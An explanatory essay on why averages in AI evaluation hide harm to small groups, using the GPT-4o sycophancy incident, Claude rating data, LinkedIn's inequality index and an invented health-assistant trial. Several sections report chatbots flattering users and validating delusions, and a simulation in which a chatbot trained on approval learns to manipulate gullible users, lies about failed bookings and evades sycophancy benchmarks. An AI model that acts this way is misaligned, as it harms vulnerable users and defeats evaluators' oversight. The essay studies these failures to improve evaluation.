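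### Newer models

The models in these trials are out of date. The Kenyan adviser used GPT-4 in 2023, the Taobao trial ended in February 2024, and the programmers in METR's first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Even the Sierra Leone trial, which began in October 2025, switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro after six weeks.

A newer model would probably do better on average, but it's harder to predict who would gain most. If it gave fewer bad suggestions, people with poor judgement would face less risk, and the harm to struggling owners in Kenya might disappear. But if it also sounded more convincing, these users might follow the remaining bad suggestions more often. A model that did the whole task itself could remove most of the differences in users' finished work, but leave some users less skilled.

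New trials will also be harder to run because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful, which METR has already found. Some researchers may have to compare a new model with an older one instead of with no AI, which would measure the difference between the models rather than the effect of using AI.

*StudentBench* (2026) uses a design better suited to evaluating new models. It randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The researchers add new models as they appear, and students with an AI tutor aren't told which model they have. So far, AI and human tutors have produced equivalent gains. The same design could show whether weaker students benefit more from newer models, but it would need many more students. Each new model leaves fewer students for every comparison,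 and detecting a difference in benefit between weaker and stronger students takes more data than detecting an average benefit.

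## How can a live product harm some users while its average ratings rise?

A company with a live product can run randomised trials far more often than academic researchers can. Fortune (2020) describes the usual kind, an A/B test, in which the company tries a change on a small, representative group of users and compares them with a control group. LinkedIn runs thousands of these tests at once.

Like other randomised trials, A/B tests give good evidence about cause, but their weakness is usually in which outcomes they measure. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's A/B tests report thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns, all in aggregate. These metrics don't record whether ChatGPT's advice worked. The thumbs ratings come only from users who choose to click, and usage figures don't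 distinguish people who find the product helpful from people who can't stop using it.

A product's average rating can rise while it harms some users if those users are too few to pull the average down. The average can also rise because the harmed users like what is harming them and rate it highly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025, and OpenAI updated it every few months. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers using several weighted reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score highly. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

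The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

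Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test had also been more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had complained that the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Testing for the problem was possible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it partly because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before.

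The case is good evidence that average user approval can miss a harmful behaviour, but much weaker evidence about who was harmed. OpenAI published no breakdown by group, so outsiders can't tell whether the update did a little harm to many people or serious harm to a few. Many users noticed the flattery and complained within days, which suggests the problem wasn't confined to a small minority.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. The withdrawn version was available for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of these cases. We also can't tell from a collection of cases how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

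### When the people affected approve

OpenAI might still have missed the problem if it had broken down its thumbs-up ratings by group. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They used a language model to flag those where Claude might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or by scripting every message the user sent to a partner. All three kinds of flagged conversation got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

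The exceptions were conversations where users had apparently acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements against their own values. Approval in these conversations was well below average, and they often contained expressions of regret. Approval was above average where users had apparently come to believe something false. People can give a low rating when they recognise a harm, but someone with a new false belief doesn't know that it is false. Breaking approval down by group could therefore make the worst-affected users look like some of the best served.

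Users rate whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down also differ from those who don't. Even so, if users strongly disliked this behaviour, it should have lowered the ratings.

Measuring the behaviour itself and breaking the results down by topic is more informative. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software development. Software made up roughly 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the risk for someone asking about their marriage.

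### A model that learns whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a company training a chatbot directly on users' approval. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. In one setting, simulated users asked it for help with problems such as gambling or drinking, and a second language model, playing the user, rated each reply from 1 to 10. Each round of training used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

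The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning they would reward a reply that encouraged their harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving appropriate advice to the vast majority.

A made-up example shows why training on approval leads a chatbot to treat only gameable users badly. If 2% of users are gameable and this treatment raises their ratings from 3 to 9, while everyone else's stay the same, the average rises by 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 points. Treating the other 98% badly would not raise their ratings, so the average is highest when the chatbot tells the two kinds of user apart.

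In the main experiment, the chatbot could identify gameable users fairly easily because it could read a description of each user that included traits such as being easily convinced. But it could also learn from an irrelevant trait. In a version where half of the users were gameable, the descriptions differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to tell them apart even faster. An evaluator would be unlikely to break results down by favourite colour, and a breakdown by age or sex would not have revealed the difference between the two groups.

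When the two kinds of user began with identical descriptions and messages, the chatbot could distinguish them only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the other users.

When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test prompts lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Mixing safety examples into the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of booking.

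The simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure rather than estimating it from real people. Language models wrote the users' descriptions and supplied their ratings, and the researchers told those models which users were gullible. Some settings were deliberately unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. An experiment with real users would have raised ethical problems. The models are also small and old by current standards, and the training relied on approval much more heavily than OpenAI's did.

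OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally. Nothing in the company's account suggests that GPT-4o singled out susceptible users.

### One user in a thousand

Suppose that users' satisfaction averages 80 out of 100. An update lowers it to zero for 0.1% of them and raises it by a tenth of a point for everyone else. The average changes by

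$$0.999 \times 0.1 - 0.001 \times 80 \approx +0.02$$

so it goes up slightly. If the product has a billion users, a million of them have had a terrible experience.

An A/B test needs far more people to detect a rare harm through average satisfaction than by counting the users harmed. Suppose an update doubles the share of users who suffer some serious harm, from 0.1% to 0.2%, and each newly harmed person's satisfaction falls by 80 points. Average satisfaction then falls by only 0.08 points. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 20 points, the test needs about 980,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. Counting harmed users instead takes about 23,500 per group. Even by counting, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% takes about 1.6 million people per group, though among a billion users that rise would mean 100,000 more people harmed.

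To count harmed users, a company has to recognise them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how many users show signs of distress. The last column applies them to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
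| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs, so they don't add up to a total. The choice of unit also matters. Possible psychosis or mania looks seven times rarer per message than per user. (The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure, since it includes implicit signs.)

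These numbers measure users' distress, not harm from ChatGPT. With so many users, some will be in crisis whatever the chatbot does, and it may well help some of them. But a bad answer could matter most to these people. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. The share of people who are susceptible can be much larger than the share who show signs in any one week.

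OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of something so rare. Suppose 0.07% of users really have signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share, and about six in ten flags would be false alarms.

Sharma and colleagues' estimate for Claude is of a similar size, but it counts conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. They found this potential in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. This estimate comes closer to measuring harm because it depends on what the chatbot wrote as well as on the user's state. It still measures only potential harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what the user did next.

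### What has OpenAI changed?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers, improve its offline and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities, since one default can't suit 500 million weekly users.

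OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model in offline tests, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The A/B tests measured the behaviour directly and compared two groups of users, but whether someone pays reveals little about how vulnerable they are.

Reducing flattery overall did not solve the problem for users in crisis. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted only 27% of the time, and an October update raised this to 92%. OpenAI had chosen conversations that models tend to get wrong, so the 27% isn't typical of real use. OpenAI also produced these scores itself, and clinicians judging answers on such topics agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

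OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. Before releasing GPT-5.5, the company also estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content in response to prompts representative of real use. This estimate helps in assessing rare harms because a test made up only of hard cases can't show how many people a failure would affect.

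OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a more recent change that lets ChatGPT keep short notes about serious warning signs and use them in later conversations. In difficult tests of the default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, this improved safe responses by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. A test that reported only average preferences would therefore have found almost no difference, although the change could be very important to a few people. The paper gives no new estimate of how common distress is.

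OpenAI still has reasons to care about usage. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says it cares less about time spent than about whether people get done what they came to do. But it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People return both to tools that help them and to tools they have come to depend on, so a rising return rate could reflect either. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

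Safer behaviour can also leave a minority worse off, at least in their own view. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of users were still using it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. Some objected that its successor was cold and discouraged the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. Their approval of the old model doesn't show whether they were losing a real benefit or a dependency. Finding out would require tracking their health, work and friendships over time.

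### Testing for inequality without naming groups

In March 2020, LinkedIn announced a way to look for uneven effects in every A/B test. Saint-Jacques and colleagues explain the need with the example of a website whose ten users each visit once a day. A change that doubles total visits could raise everyone to two visits a day, or it could raise four users to 4.4 and drop the other six to 0.4. The average is 2 either way, so an ordinary A/B report would look the same.

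LinkedIn therefore also calculates the Atkinson index of inequality for each arm of the test:

$$\hat{\delta} = I_\epsilon^{\text{new version}} - I_\epsilon^{\text{old version}}$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, the index would be 0 if everyone's visits doubled and 0.48 in the uneven case. A difference of 0.01 means a person with that $\epsilon$ would rather give up 1% of all visits than launch the change. The method needs no group labels, so it can detect a divide nobody thought to look for, such as between people with strong and weak professional networks.

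Many tests include only some of a site's users, so LinkedIn also estimates what would happen to inequality across the whole site. The two results can point in opposite directions. Suppose a site has three equally large groups, and a test that leaves out the least active one raises the middle group's visits:

| | Least active | Middle | Most active | Index, tested groups | Index, whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
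| Old version | 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.32 |
| New version | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.34 |

Inequality disappears among the people in the test but grows across the site, because the least active group has fallen further behind.

Each month, LinkedIn's reviewers pick the experiments with the largest effects on inequality, in either direction, and meet the teams behind them. They encourage teams that reduced inequality to do more of the same. When inequality has risen, they usually recommend looking for the groups whose outcomes are diverging, for instance by country or network strength.

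After more than a year and thousands of experiments at LinkedIn, Saint-Jacques and colleagues reported that changes with no average effect often affected some users, but didn't say how often. In one case, promoting a feature did no harm on average elsewhere on the site but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Faster pages and a version of the app for slow connections helped the least active members most. Many of the effects, good and bad, surprised the teams responsible.

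Some users can lose even when the index stays the same, because it compares two distributions without tracking individuals. If half of users visit ten times a week and half visit twice, and a change makes the two groups swap visit rates, neither the average nor the index changes. The index is also insensitive to very rare harm. If everyone visits ten times a week and a change cuts this to once for 0.1% of users, the index with $\epsilon = 1$ rises only from 0 to 0.0014. A monthly review of the most extreme experiments would probably never include this one.

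The larger limitation is that LinkedIn applies the index mainly to engagement, such as visits and job applications, which isn't the same as benefit. Someone who finds a job after two visits is better off than someone still searching after fifty. For chatbots, more use may even be a warning sign. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and MIT, including a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more. Either way, if a lonely person went from one conversation a day to ten, matching the heaviest users, the index would fall, and a reviewer could mistake that for progress.

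## How should a breakdown enter the decision to release a system?

OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because users rated it well, although expert testers had doubts. A breakdown by group can cause the same conflict just before a launch, when the average result is good but the result for a few people is bad. Agreeing on how a bad result should affect the release is easier before anyone knows which group will get it.

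### A procedure and an invented case

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Name the users, the uses and the baseline.
2. Choose the groups, weights and floors before seeing any results.
3. Test the system, and report the average, the spread, the worst-group result and its uncertainty.
4. Decide by the rule, and give reasons for any departure from it.
5. Keep measuring after release.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends something similar to step 2 for medical devices. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), asks manufacturers to set criteria for success in advance, justify them clinically and plan the analysis of subgroups.

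Suppose a company has built a health assistant, a chatbot that helps people decide whether a symptom needs an ambulance, a doctor's appointment or rest at home. The company expects 10% of users to have low literacy. Without the assistant, most people would search the web or ask a relative, so that is the baseline. The company would also have to look at age and language, but this example divides users only by literacy.

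It weights the two groups by their share of users and sets two requirements. First, each group's estimated gain must be at least zero, with a 95% confidence interval that rules out a loss of more than 5 points. Second, the share of people who stay at home when they need urgent care must not rise in either group. The 5-point margin keeps the trial affordable. If a group's true gain is 5 points, from 50% to 55%, ruling out any loss would take about 1,560 people from that group with the assistant and 1,560 without it. Ruling out a loss of more than 5 points would take about 390 with and 390 without.

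The company then runs a randomised trial with 600 people from each group in each arm. Researchers read the scenarios aloud so that the trial tests how people cope with the assistant's answers rather than with written handouts.

| | Other users | Low-literacy users | All users, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision without the assistant | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Right decision with it | 72% | 42% | 69% |
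| Gain in points (95% interval) | +12 (7 to 17) | −8 (−14 to −2) | +10 (5 to 15) |
| Wrongly stay at home without it | 4% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Wrongly stay at home with it | 3% | 9% | 3.6% |

Both averages improve. The dangerous mistake becomes slightly rarer overall but nearly twice as common among people with low literacy. If each arm had sampled 1,200 people in proportion to the user population, only 120 would have had low literacy, and the interval for the effect on them would have run from −21 to +5, too wide to show whether they lost or gained.

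The trial also has to count people who give up halfway through a conversation. Barocas and colleagues describe the equivalent mistake in face recognition, where testing only on photographs in which software has already found a face leaves out everyone whose face the software missed.

### What to do about a bad group result

The assistant misses both floors, so the company can't release it to everyone as it is. It has five options:

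| Response | What it would do here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Protect low-literacy users | Other users go without the benefit |
| Restrict | Offer the assistant only to people who read well | The company has to find out who they are |
| Warn | Tell people that the answers may be hard to follow | A warning is more text for people who struggle with text |
| Repair | Make the answers easier to understand | It takes time and needs a new trial |
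| Tailor | Give different users different answers | The company may misjudge who needs what |

In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) defend restricting a system to certain groups in some cases. One of their examples is a tool from Cambridge that predicts how breast cancer patients will do under different treatments. The researchers built it with data from almost a million women and offered it only for women. Men make up about 1% of cases, and their disease differs biologically. Leaving men out didn't make them worse off, whereas a tool trained on so few men might have recommended the wrong treatment. Vandersluis and Savulescu think withholding the tool from women as well would have been levelling down.

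The second example is harder. Google trained a tool for recognising skin conditions on 16,530 cases, of which only 46 showed the darkest skin type, though it collected more data before launching an app. There isn't enough public information to tell whether the app harmed dark-skinned patients, so the paper treats that as a hypothetical. If the app mostly gave them extra false alarms, and these led more people to effective treatment, Google should offer it to everyone and publish its accuracy for each group. If it did them more harm than good, there would be a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned patients for now. Google would then owe the excluded patients an explanation, additional services and an urgent effort to collect the missing data.

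Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, add that the patients a model fails may not match any familiar category such as sex or age. A model can instead estimate its uncertainty about each patient and pass the doubtful cases to a doctor. But that estimate may also be wrong for unusual patients, so Goetz and colleagues advise against relying on it alone when the stakes are high. They also warn that excluding people by social group could extend a history of exclusion. The two papers share an author, so their support for restriction isn't independent.

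The argument for restriction is weaker for the health assistant. Vandersluis and Savulescu rely on a gap in knowledge that money can't quickly close, whereas the health assistant's problem is that it doesn't give its advice until the fourth paragraph, and the company can fix that. Restriction would also work badly because many people hide that they read poorly. If half of the people who read poorly got past a reading check, half of the harm would remain.

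To fix this, the company writes a plain version that puts the advice first and has a read-aloud option, then runs a second trial with new participants and new scenarios. Low-literacy users now gain 5 points, with an interval of about −1 to +11, and they wrongly stay at home 4% of the time. Other users gain 10 points instead of 12, because the shorter answers leave out some detail that helped them. The plain version meets both floors, but its average gain is 9.5 points, half a point below the original's.

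### Should the system adapt to the user?

Tailoring could in principle avoid the trade-off between the groups. If everyone got the version that suited them better, the average gain would be 11.3 points. But suppose the company uses software to guess from people's messages who needs the plain version, and the software recognises half of the low-literacy users and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

| | Other users | Low-literacy users | Average gain |
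|---|---|---|---|
| Original for everyone | +12 | −8 | +10.0 |
| Plain version for everyone | +10 | +5 | +9.5 |
| Software guesses | +11.8 | −1.5 | +10.5 |
| Everyone gets the better version | +12 | +5 | +11.3 |

Guessing gives a higher average than either version alone, but low-literacy users are still worse off than with no assistant. The software would have to recognise at least 62% of them for the group to be no worse off.

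Recent evidence gives some support to tailoring. When Kempermann and colleagues added facts about the user to the question, a language model rated the answers to highly vulnerable users as somewhat safer. ChatGPT's answers also became safer when OpenAI let it keep notes on serious warning signs.

Tailoring can also go wrong. In the experiment by Choukhmane and colleagues, a gender label made GPT-5.2's financial advice slightly more cautious for women. This was stereotyping, because the label replaced information about what the person wanted. For people who read poorly, the more obvious danger is an answer made simpler by leaving out a treatment they could have had. A company that records who reads poorly also holds information that could embarrass those people if it leaked, or help someone sell them a bad loan.

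None of these studies followed real users to see whether tailored advice left them better off. Until someone does, it seems safer to ask people what they need than to infer it from who they are. The health assistant could show everyone the plain version first and offer a button for more detail, with the same recommendation in both. The company would need to test this too, since some people who need the plain version will press the button.

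If the assistant passes and the company releases it, the company could phone a random sample of users who have agreed to it, including extra people with low literacy, and have a nurse judge whether they chose the right care. This is a better check than thumbs-up ratings, which would miss someone who ignored a dangerous symptom and happened to recover. Detecting a rise from 4% to 8% in the dangerous mistake would take about 550 calls to low-literacy users before the change and 550 after. The company should also decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the assistant, and repeat the trial when it changes the underlying model.

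### Can a floor keep a good system from the majority?

Vandersluis and Savulescu object to waiting until a medical system works for every group, because patients it could already help will die in the meantime. The invented case involves the same kind of trade-off. If a million people a month would use the original assistant, then with a two-month delay other users would make 216,000 fewer right decisions, while low-literacy users would avoid a net loss of 16,000.

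One reply is that a floor needn't require equality. The company's first floor compares each group with its own baseline, so a system that helped one group by 12 points and the other by 1 could pass. Missing a floor doesn't have to mean delay either, since the company may be able to restrict or repair the system sooner. The people who benefit from the 216,000 right decisions are also different from those who wrongly stay at home, so someone with chest pain and poor reading skills gets nothing in return for the risk.

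These replies don't remove the conflict when a repair would take years, restriction is impractical and the disease is deadly. A strict floor could then cause many more deaths than it prevented, and would be hard to defend. A floor can also block a good system by chance. If low-literacy users truly gained 5 points but only 120 of them were in each arm, their estimated gain would have about a one in five chance of falling below zero. For both reasons, a failed floor should lead to more data and a review on a set date, not an indefinite ban.

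The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, makes a broader version of the objection. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. The comment is about regulation in general, not floors for groups. It doesn't estimate how much harm delay would cause, which a regulator would need to know to weigh the two sides.

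### What do developers have to disclose?

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, including intersectional ones. Two years later, Barocas and colleagues noted that few well-known breakdowns came from developers, perhaps because companies seldom published them. They thought model cards might change this.

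Large AI companies now publish much longer system cards, but these contain little about groups of users. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives exam results in 13 languages and reports sycophancy separately for free and paying users. It also includes BBQ, which tests for stereotypes about people mentioned in a question rather than how well the model serves the person asking. A clinic couldn't use any of this to predict how well the model would work for patients who read poorly.

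The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include, "when appropriate", how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover accuracy for those groups as well as overall accuracy. The Act does not list which groups to test or set a minimum score for them.

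Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, sets their start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would apply to the health assistant if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where duties can be reduced because a product's own safety law gives equal protection.

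The rules on sensitive data already apply. Under Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, developers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The article extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. The conditions are strict:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough
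- the organisation limits reuse of the data, protects it and controls who has access
- no other party receives or sees the data
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- its records explain why it needed the data

The EU's data protection bodies asked in January for such use to remain strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text includes that limit. For systems that aren't high-risk, the article expressly creates no duty to look for bias. The ban on sharing also seems to make it harder for an outsider to check the results. Reading ability isn't in itself a sensitive category, so the company in the example could probably test for it under ordinary privacy law.

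The FDA's draft is more specific about groups. It recommends analysing results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, clinical site and equipment, and by the user's skill where that matters. A manufacturer that makes a claim about a subgroup needs to test enough people in it to support the claim statistically. Otherwise a "reasonable" number is enough, which could leave a serious problem undetected in a small group. The FDA notes that poor results in a subgroup may make a device unsafe for those patients and narrow the population it is meant for, which in effect restricts its use. For many tools that assist doctors, the FDA also wants to know how well the doctor and device perform together.

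All of this is advice that the FDA hasn't finalised. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing the guidance is a priority for fiscal year 2027. Guidance on chatbots is further behind. In August the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI and monitor them after release. Its paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance, as *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools spread.

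### Who should set the weights?

Without the floors, the choice between the original assistant and the plain version would depend entirely on the weights. If low-literacy users have weight $w$, the original's lead in average gain is

$$2(1-w) - 13w$$

which is positive only when $w$ is below about 13%. The company's figure of 10%, the group's share of expected users, favours the original. If the group made up 18% of the public and a health service weighted by population, it would choose the plain version from the same data.

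The company knows its product and will have to pay for any repair. But it also wants to launch, and its customers may not be the people at risk, as with the fraud-detection team that let its client choose the metric.

A regulator answers to the public and can hold competitors to the same rule, so that they can't undercut a careful company. But regulators are slow, as the FDA's unfinished draft illustrates, and a single set of weights would suit neither a skin-cancer tool nor a health chatbot. The EU and the FDA largely let the developer make the first choice of groups and criteria, although FDA reviewers can question that choice.

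The people affected know about harms that outsiders miss, as the disabled contributors to DisaBench showed, and they bear the consequences. But they can be hard to represent. People with low literacy, for example, rarely have an organisation that could negotiate for them, and they may disagree among themselves. Barocas and colleagues point out that some people may not want an evaluation, because a dataset that records who belongs to which group can be used against them. Asking those people only about weights would be too late, because the data would already have been collected.

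It probably makes sense to divide the decision. The people affected could help decide whether to collect data about them, which groups to test and which harms count, with pay for their time and a right to object. A regulator could set minimum standards for dangerous mistakes and for services that people can't avoid. For systems that meet those standards, the developer could choose how much each group counts, provided it publishes those weights, each group's results and the point at which the ranking would change. If the original version leads only when low-literacy users count for less than 13%, a health service that gives them a weight of 18% could then choose the other version.
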